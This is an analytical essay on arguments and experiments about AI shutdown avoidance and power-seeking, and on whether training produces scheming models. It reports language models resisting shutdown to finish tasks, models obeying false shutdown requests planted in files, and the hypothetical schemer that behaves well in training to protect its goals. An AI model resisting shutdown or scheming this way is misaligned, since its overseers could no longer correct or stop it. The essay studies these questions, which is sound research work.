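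Their example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin. If the coin is at the right end of every training level, the compatible set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. Both kinds of goal fit everything the agent did in training, but the best moves under each differ when the coin is in the middle of a level.

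We can rearrange the rewards of unvisited states and still have a compatible goal, as long as no untried action in training leads to those states. If one did, a large enough reward there would make that action better than the one the agent took. Krakovna and Kramar don't list this condition, but CoinRun meets it, because no move in a level with the coin at the end leads to a level with the coin elsewhere.

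### Swapping two rewards

Suppose the agent enters a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further states, none of which it saw in training. Some of these are recurrent states, to which the agent can return with certainty any number of times. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' examples it collected that reward for ever.

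Let V be the expected number of discounted visits to a recurrent state if the agent goes there and keeps returning. If shutdown is optimal, then

r(shutdown) ≥ V · r(recurrent).

When V is greater than 1 and shutdown is optimal, the reward for shutdown must be larger than the reward for the recurrent state. If the two rewards are swapped, repeatedly returning to the recurrent state earns V times the larger reward, while shutdown earns the smaller reward once, so shutdown is no longer optimal. For example, if V = 2 and the rewards are 6 for shutdown, 2 for the recurrent state and 0 everywhere else, shutdown earns 6 in total and the recurrent state earns 4. After the swap, shutdown earns 2 and the recurrent state earns 12.

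V rises above 1 once the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. If a state is ten steps away and the agent can stay there after reaching it, V is about 0.004 when the discount rate γ is 0.5 and about 3.9 when γ is 0.9. The swap therefore works for more recurrent states when the agent is more patient.

With n such states, each goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown yields n different goals that lead it to avoid shutdown, because each swap moves the large reward to a different state. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetable decision-makers then applies within the compatible set. In every orbit, at least n goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown for each one that leads it to accept, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

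### The uniform draw

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for research on how likely those assumptions are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, non-negative rewards, and a high discount rate. Finally, they assume that the new situation is so different that the agent can't return from it to any state it knew in training.

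If every goal is equally likely to be drawn, the share n/(n + 1) is also a probability. Suppose there are nine recurrent states and a shutdown state, and ten possible goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different one of these states and 0 to everything else. Nine of the ten goals avoid shutdown, so a uniform draw gives a 90% chance of avoiding it. But if training is ten times as likely to produce the goal that rewards shutdown as each of the other nine, the agent accepts shutdown with probability 10/(10 + 9) = 10/19, or about 53%.

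If the accepting goal is w times as likely as each of its n rivals, the probability of accepting shutdown is w/(w + n). With n = 9, it is about 92% when w = 100 and about 1% when w = 1/10. The theorem does not constrain w, which depends on the training method and the data.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, singles out this assumption as implausible. He imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The three bad options hardly make the person less likely to walk away, because they have learned from other cases that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Under the uniform draw, however, an agent that has never encountered an albino snake has learned nothing relevant, and each extra option lowers the chance that it will leave the snake alone.

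Thorstad points out that neural networks represent features shared by many situations, rather than learning one state at a time in this way. A model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will therefore probably leave an albino one alone too. He also notes that "equally likely" needs a definition when there are infinitely many reward functions, and suggests bounding and rounding the rewards to get a finite set. Neither his argument nor the theorem establishes which features a network will learn, and it can generalise just as reliably from the wrong ones.

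### CoinRun and the choice between compatible goals

Krakovna and Kramar took their CoinRun example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

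An agent can also hit the coin by accident, which makes raw scores misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

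When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the test, and further randomisation helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result from a replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

A uniform draw from the compatible goals would predict neither result. With the coin always at the end, the compatible set includes goals that reward almost any behaviour in the test levels, so agents trained from different random seeds should have behaved in many different ways. Instead, they consistently went right. With the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels, the set still includes countless goals that fit the training levels and reward something strange in all other levels, yet the agents mostly learned to go for the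 coin. In both cases, training strongly favoured a few simple goals, though in the first case it favoured the wrong one.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when it is easier to learn, perhaps because it uses simpler features or gives reward more often. The amount of variety in training needed to prevent this differs between tasks. In one maze game, the agents learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been in training. When the experimenters instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

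In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Each object shared either its colour or its shape with the training target, and the reward didn't favour either feature. Counting the goals compatible with training gives no reason to expect 89% rather than 50%.

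The CoinRun agents also cast doubt on the assumption that an agent learns a single goal that a reward function can describe. Each network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times. If its goal had been to reach the place it rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall.

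### What follows from symmetry alone

Uniformity is a strong assumption about the measure. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of the argument holds under weaker assumptions. He also drops the discounted rewards of reinforcement learning. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches are choices and others are chance events, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent picks the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

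Tarsney defines a "random agent" as one whose utility function is drawn from a distribution with three properties. The distribution is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment of utilities is. It is regular, so every region of possible utility functions has positive probability. It is also almost surely non-uniform, so the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. The agent breaks ties at random.

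These properties describe an observer who knows that the agent has goals but knows nothing else about them. They allow the distribution to favour some orbits heavily over others, and they don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

Tarsney defines more power as access to a wider range of lotteries. He calls power weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch as the less powerful one. Power is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition has to hold for every distribution with the three properties. The results depend on what counts as a wider range.

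| Kind of power | When branch A gives more power than branch B | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its boundary | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | After relabelling outcomes, A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | After relabelling outcomes, all of B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its boundary | Strict |

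Surviving usually gives an agent more power in the sense of inclusion. An agent that no longer exists has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, which a surviving agent could normally also get by doing nothing. Extra money or computing power may come close to interiority, since it can help with almost any goal. Tarsney acknowledges that both examples are idealised. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely apply exactly.

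Permuted inclusion is more flexible and resembles Turner and colleagues' idea that one set of options contains a copy of another. Tarsney shows by example why it gives only weak convergence. Going up gives a lottery over outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down gives more power. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference goes down. Only agents that would have gone down anyway choose the extra lottery, so the split stays at 50–50.

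Rankings of this kind also cannot settle some choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice and gives the other nine equal chances. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for all others, prefers the first branch, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for all others, prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

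Distributions that concentrate on either type of agent can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions, as long as they leave a little probability for everything else. He uses this to prove that no complete ranking of decision trees can be even weakly convergent while its strict preferences are strictly convergent. Any definition of power that ignores where goals come from must leave some options unranked or fail to predict which option a random agent will choose. Turner and colleagues' POWER can rank every state only because it assumes a distribution over reward functions.

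Tarsney expects the results to be more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. With absolute power, an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no alternative could have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as valuable, and an agent might run considerable risks to get it. In a world of many competing powers, seeking power requires sacrifices, including other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life, so convergence may not be very informative there.

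This conditional claim is plausible, but it applies to real systems only if their goals are roughly as symmetric as those of a random agent. Tarsney explicitly doesn't argue that they are, and he allows that trained agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Training is designed to break the symmetry by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. He also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others, which it doesn't always. If friends ordering a pizza would all defer to anyone who asked for different toppings, each of them has absolute power over the order at once.

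### Gallow's measure

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, the philosopher whom Thorstad cites, also starts from random desires but gets less uniform results. He uses standard decision theory to work out what an agent called Sia would do with such desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving her present desires. He also finds some bias towards actions that open up more choices later, simply because more plans begin with such actions.

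These biases can conflict. Keeping options open makes the outcome less predictable, so the bias against leaving things to chance counts against doing so. Gallow writes that he has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision. If he is right, we can't infer from random desires alone that an agent will usually take the option that gives it more power.

Gallow acknowledges that his results depend on how he spreads probability over Sia's desires. He says his assumptions about rationality are ordinary, so critics should object to this distribution and say which one they would use instead. In his set-up, how well one possible world satisfies Sia is independent of how well any other world does. Goals that come from training on examples are unlikely to be like that, because a network that learned to value one outcome will normally respond in a similar way to outcomes that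 resemble it. Tarsney avoids the assumption of independence, but as a result he can rank fewer choices.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Since 2025, several groups have measured what language models do when someone tells them to stop. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

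These rates depended heavily on the models' instructions. Thorstad reports that telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a similar environment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, running 1,000 trials per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

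| Condition | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 trials each with o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish their task and were unsure which instruction took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the failures without advance instruction and 89% of those with it. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but considers this environment too noisy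 to measure one. It also found that the original experimenters' clarified prompts worked less well than its own.

Readers disputed this interpretation in the comments. One argued that the behaviour is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, because shutdown would prevent the model from completing its task. On this view, an explicit instruction outweighs the model's reason to resist shutdown but doesn't remove it, and developers can't forbid every harmful means one by one. A defender of the analysis replied that a goal supplied in a prompt is much less worrying than one that a model carries across contexts. If developers can set the goal in each session, they can also add a rule that shutdown comes first.

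They disagree about whether broad rules will keep working as systems get better at long tasks. The defender admitted that telling the model only to obey the user's intent would probably not have been enough here, since the model was unsure what the user intended. This concession matters because the people who write instructions for real agents won't foresee every conflict. But the experiments don't show that the models valued their own survival apart from the task.

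In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more ordinary circumstances. They took records of AI agents doing software work, cut them off at a chosen point and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. The experiment covered seven models, six kinds of request, ten positions in each record and 50 records from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests.

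Across all models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 3.6% did not comply on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, which consists of real conversations between developers and AI agents. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

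Without the signature check or a named operator, the rates were much higher in most cases. Qwen reached 47.5% on Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 rose from 3.9% to 29.1%, and Fable 5 rose from zero to 23.0%. The two sets of runs differ in other ways, including the number of positions tested, but the size of the change suggests that a request's authority matters a great deal. Ignoring an unverified message can be the right response. When Biyani and colleagues planted false shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

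Doubts about authority don't explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had verified the signature. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first (25.8% of failures on SWE-chat and 22.0% on Terminal-Bench) and being nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, though the warning came with an order to stop. These are only the reasons the models wrote, and they gave none for more than half of the failures on SWE-bench. Some failures were mild, such as the 18.5% on SWE-chat in which the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

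Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave real transcripts, but 0.95 or more for the other two collections. The low rate on SWE-chat is therefore harder to attribute to the tested model recognising a test, although these estimates don't show what that model had noticed.

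### Whether the tests bear on the theorem

None of these experiments tests Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which concerns the share of goals compatible with training that favour avoiding shutdown. The experimenters measured propensities, meaning how often particular models behaved in a certain way under stated conditions. Biyani and colleagues point out that the models in their tests pursued goals given in the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would act on a misaligned goal it had acquired in training. Nor did they test whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown request from being sent. The models were also not optimal agents, and if their developers had trained them on requests to stop, the situation was not new in the sense the theorem requires.

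For these reasons, a resistance rate of 0.3% does not refute the theorem, just as a rate of 95% would not confirm it. The low rates do count against using the uniform draw to forecast how such models behave. An agent in the middle of a software task can do many things other than stop, so a forecast based on counting them would be that most agents continue, but nearly all of them stopped in the tests with signed requests.

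The high rates in the maths experiment support the simpler idea that an unfinished task can give a system a reason to avoid interruption. This idea doesn't depend on counting goals. Clearer instructions can also lead the same models to give more weight to a request to stop, and any forecast would have to account for this.

To test the uniform draw directly, experimenters would train many agents in the same way, place each one in an unfamiliar state where it could shut down or go to any of n recurrent states, and vary n. If training picked uniformly among compatible goals, at most half the agents should shut down when n = 1, and at most a tenth when n = 9. The CoinRun experiments come closer to this design than the tests on language models, because the agents' goals came from training. However, the game gave the agents no option to shut down.

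## The argument that most models that train well are schemers

An AI system that wanted to keep running could still accept every shutdown request during training if it expected its developers to retrain it when it refused. Such a system would be a schemer. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether ordinary training is likely to produce schemers.

One counting argument he examines is that schemers seem to outnumber the other models that do well in training, because many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme. Unlike the results on power-seeking and shutdown, this is not a theorem. Nobody has defined the set of models exactly or proved anything about it, and the conclusion depends on an unstated measure.

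### Four kinds of model that earn high reward

Carlsmith considers models that make plans to achieve goals and that understand they are in training. In his example, a model gets a reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period whose results training takes into account. He divides the models that would earn high reward into four kinds.

| Kind of model | What it ultimately wants | Why it collects coins |
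|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | Coins are its goal |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that coincides with coins in training, such as gold objects of any kind | Coins are the only gold objects it meets in training |
| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond this episode, such as paperclips or staples for all time | Good results protect its goal from retraining and may bring it power later |

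The first three kinds need goals closely connected to coins or reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, as long as behaving well in training is an effective way to achieve it. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't endorse it. On the most natural reading, it assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser, is equally likely to produce each individual model. He sees no good reason to believe that, since the four kinds of model differ in ways that could affect training. He adds in a footnote that the set of possible goals seems infinite, so his "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure.

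He illustrates the problem with Bob, who is going out to eat in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob eats Chinese food is 1,000/1,101, or about 91%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33%. Similarly, if the four kinds of model in the table are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 25%, however many goals a schemer could have.

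Counting possible models can also mislead because it ignores how strongly training selects among them. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build cars every day. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't, and supposes that each step of SGD can at least halve the set of goals that remain. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if something in training favours non-schemers, and reward alone may not, because all four kinds of model earn it. He suggests that training might select against schemers because they have to do extra reasoning, and a model could use that computation to earn more reward.

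He is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version. A model might also behave well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get a raise, but he gives that possibility little weight because so few goals lead to it. He describes the argument as "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether it appeals to him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

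Carlsmith also argues that a schemer-like goal may be the easiest one for SGD to reach. Suppose a model comes to understand its training before it has a goal that earns full reward. SGD may then make whatever small change to the model's goal raises the reward most easily. If schemer-like goals are common, one of them may be the nearest to the model's current goal, unless they are all clustered far away from it. They might be, because each of them requires a model that cares about the current episode to start caring about what happens afterwards. Training has also already pulled the model towards the goal that developers reward, so that goal may be nearer. And SGD works in tiny steps, so it would find a schemer-like goal only if becoming slightly more of a schemer already earned slightly more reward.

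### The same count predicts that networks memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits, meaning that it fits the training data but fails on new data, can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

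Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The training set has 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all of them correctly is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

For any unseen problem, only one in 19,999 of these functions gives the right answer. If each function were equally likely, a trained network would on average get 0.005% of new problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise. Wider networks can compute more functions, most of which do badly on new problems, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

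Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by building "poisoned" networks. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a second set of examples, while it still had to do well on the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a separate test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same data gave a network with 98.5% test accuracy. Many of the poisoned networks had weights close to those that ordinary training passed through, but SGD rarely ends at such a network unless somebody changes the training to favor one.

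The addition example refutes the strict counting argument. In that example, the same inference from a larger number of models to a higher probability is wrong by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude. The inference relies on the same uniform measure as the no-free-lunch theorem.

It is less clear that the example makes schemers unlikely. A schemer that could add would answer new addition problems correctly, because wrong answers would expose it or lower its reward. It would behave differently only when it saw a good opportunity to gain power. Schemers and honest models would both succeed on new examples of a familiar kind, so neural networks' success on such examples is evidence against overfitting but not against scheming. Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply to the essay, asking which property SGD favours that generalising networks have and schemers lack. He observed that a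 schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

He also defended the hazy argument with another story about Bob. The city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob spent his free afternoon playing golf. A guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong, but this hardly changes what we should expect about his dinner. Likewise, Carlsmith argues, counting functions gives the wrong prediction about overfitting, but this doesn't show that counting goals is worthless. The comparison understates the evidence against counting goals. A taste for golf has little to do with a taste in food, whereas the same optimiser and the same kind of network determine both how a model adds and which goals it acquires. We know that this process strongly favours some solutions over others, so after a count that ignores this bias has failed for functions, we should trust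 it less for goals.

### Indifference and Bertrand's chords

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to favour any outcome should consider all of them equally likely. The principle works for a fair die because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. If we instead describe the die by its angles of rotation about three axes and consider every angle equally likely, we should expect it to come to rest balanced on a corner or an edge most of the time. If we consider only two outcomes for any event, that it happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

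The best-known illustration comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, "at random", what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

Suppose we choose the two ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

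We could instead choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius. A chord is longer than a side exactly when its distance from the centre is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or we could choose a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is then longer than a side when the midpoint falls within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

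Each answer is correct for one way of drawing chords. We can't choose between them if we only know that the chord is "random", but we can if we watch how the chords are drawn. For AI models, the training recipe corresponds to the method of drawing. Counting goals, functions or kinds of model treats whatever is counted as equally likely, and none of these counts describes what SGD does.

Belrose and Pope say that most philosophers have concluded that the principle of indifference is false. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to the variables that explain the others. If a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained everything it did, this version might allow a uniform measure over goals but not over functions. They respond that a model's goals are only a convenient summary of its behaviour, and that training a whole network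 for a task is unlikely to create such a slot. Carlsmith objects that explicit goals do explain actions, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Even if he is right, training would fill the slot, so a uniform measure would still need a reason to think that training puts each goal there equally often.

Carlsmith's better defence is that we often can't avoid this kind of reasoning. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to think that any given resident is very unlikely to be guilty. He asks critics of the principle to explain why this works. In the murder case, though, everyone agrees that we should count residents, and there is no comparable case for counting surnames or households. With AI models, the whole dispute is about what to count, and different choices move the answer from 25% to nearly 100%. Carlsmith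 accepts that good evidence about SGD would quickly outweigh any such starting point.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we should assign a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less" to scheming emerging spontaneously. Their criticism of counting doesn't support a figure that low, since it only removes a reason for a high one. They briefly offer some positive evidence and leave the details to a later essay. Networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer being watched. Deep networks also behave much like collections of shallow ones, in which long chains of reasoning would be hard to carry out. This second point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they act, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the shutdown tests. Neither point is strong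 enough to lower the probability to 0.1%.

### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier version of the counting argument Carlsmith cites, replied that the critics had counted the wrong things. According to other readers in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, he thinks one should count settings of the network's weights, or computer programs, rather than functions. Simple functions then count for more, because they leave many of the weights free to take any value. This way of counting implies that networks should generalise, as they do.

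Suppose, for example, that 30 yes-or-no settings determine what a network computes. A simple rule that fits the data requires ten particular settings. The other 20 can take any values, so 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, compute the rule. A memorised list of answers requires 25 particular settings, so only 2⁵ = 32 combinations produce it. Even if there are 1,000 such lists for one rule, they account for only 32,000 combinations, or about 3% of those that fit the data.

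Hubinger's correction therefore answers the overfitting example, but a conclusion about schemers requires the same calculation for goals. One reader of the essay argues that this calculation favours schemers, because the instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory. The shorter instruction is enough for a schemer, since a capable planner with any goal would see the benefit of behaving well in training.

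In the toy network, suppose that specifying the developers' goal takes 12 settings, which a schemer can leave to chance. This multiplies the number of schemers by 2¹² = 4,096. But a schemer also needs a way to work out when to behave well and when to stop. If this takes two additional settings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schemers for every honest model, but if it takes 20, there are 2⁸ = 256 honest models for every schemer. The ratio depends on the difference between these two description lengths, and nobody has measured either in a real network.

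The reader who made the argument thinks that the second number should be close to zero, because a powerful AI would already be able to plan ahead and deceive. But a schemer would have to use these abilities constantly, keeping track of what is true and what it is pretending, and the reader agrees that this takes some computation. Carlsmith thinks that the first number may be small as well. If 1% of a model with a trillion weights stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, then each takes up at most a millionth of the model. All four of his kinds of model have to understand such concepts anyway, so adopting one as a goal may require little more than a pointer to it. He expects the extra reasoning to count against schemers more than a simpler goal counts in their favor, although he isn't confident that either matters much. But even small differences matter when counting settings, since ten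 yes-or-no settings change the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

Another defender in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay grants that a count needs a measure but denies that the choice matters much. The defender claims that any reasonable measure, including one meant to describe what neural networks favour, gives most of its weight to goals that differ from human values. Such a result would be valuable, and Tarsney's theorems on power have the same form, since they hold for every distribution with three stated properties. But the defender doesn't say what makes a measure reasonable, so nobody can prove the claim or look for exceptions.

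An opponent in the same discussion doubts this argument because data can rule out most of a space without singling out one point, and what remains may all be close to the target. For example, if a coin with an unknown bias lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value of the bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The opponent also cites chatbots that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training, and the CoinRun agents that learned to pursue the coin.

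These examples don't show that every model acquires the right goal. Other CoinRun agents acquired a wrong one, but that isn't scheming. Even if every reasonable measure favoured goals that differ from ours, many of those goals would concern only the task at hand and give a model no reason to deceive anyone. The defender's claim, if true, would support a prediction of misaligned models. To predict schemers, the defender would also have to show that the models' goals extend beyond the episode and that the models expect to benefit from waiting.

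### What random sampling finds

One merit of Hubinger's proposal is that researchers can test whether the share of parameter settings predicts what training produces. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the probability that SGD arrives at a particular function from random starting weights with the probability of getting that function by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data.

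In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They classified each trained network by its answers on 100 other images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 10³⁰, all compatible with the training data. Drawing random weights until some fit all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the second probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when the networks are infinitely wide.

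The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of the 10³⁰ functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both. On average, SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images and random sampling 1.61%. A function drawn uniformly from the 10³⁰ would have misclassified about half. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for clothing photographs, film reviews and radar measurements, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from how a network's weights determine its function, and only secondarily from the optimiser.

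The results strongly support counting parameter settings rather than functions, at least in small networks that answer yes-or-no questions, but they are too rough for forecasting rare properties. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. A difference of that size hardly matters when the alternatives differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, as they did here, but a developer who wanted to know whether 1% or 10% of training runs produce a schemer would need a more precise estimate.

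Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried random sampling directly with a method called Guess and Check, which draws random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that these networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, though only on very simple tasks. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than bad ones.

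*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes later experiments by Peleg and Hein, who found flaws in Chiang and colleagues' comparison. In Peleg and Hein's tests, Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, because widening a network improved the results of gradient descent but not those of Guess and Check.

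Alexander and colleagues then proved that both outcomes are possible. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. For some types of network, including purely linear ones, Guess and Check generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than random weights chosen without looking at the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well in such cases. But when a linear network's weights are drawn in a particular way, Guess and Check improves as the network gets deeper, until it generalises perfectly. So even in this simple setting, whether a count of parameter settings predicts what training does depends on the shape of the network.

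Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general result in favour of random sampling. Suppose that a small network with width w and depth d explains the data, and that we draw the weights of a larger network, with width W and depth D, uniformly from all those within fixed limits that fit n training examples. With high probability, the larger network's error rate on new inputs is at most of the order of

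w · d · W · D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the small network has a width of 10 and a depth of 3, and the large one a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10, the product is 300,000. The bound therefore becomes useful once the number of examples is well above that, although the large network has about nine million weights. The reason is that the large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways. Together, these copies occupy far more volume than the settings that fit the data and generalise badly.

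The bound gets weaker as W increases, so it doesn't contradict the failures that Alexander and colleagues found in very wide networks. Madhow and Wang call their random draw the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and use it to find out how much generalisation needs no help from the optimiser. The rule doesn't describe how SGD chooses weights.

### Weighing a single trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate, for one trained network at a time, the volume of the region of weights around it in which the network behaves almost identically. They move away from the trained weights in random directions until the network's outputs change by more than a set amount, and estimate the volume from the distances. They can then calculate the probability that a random draw of weights would land in that region.

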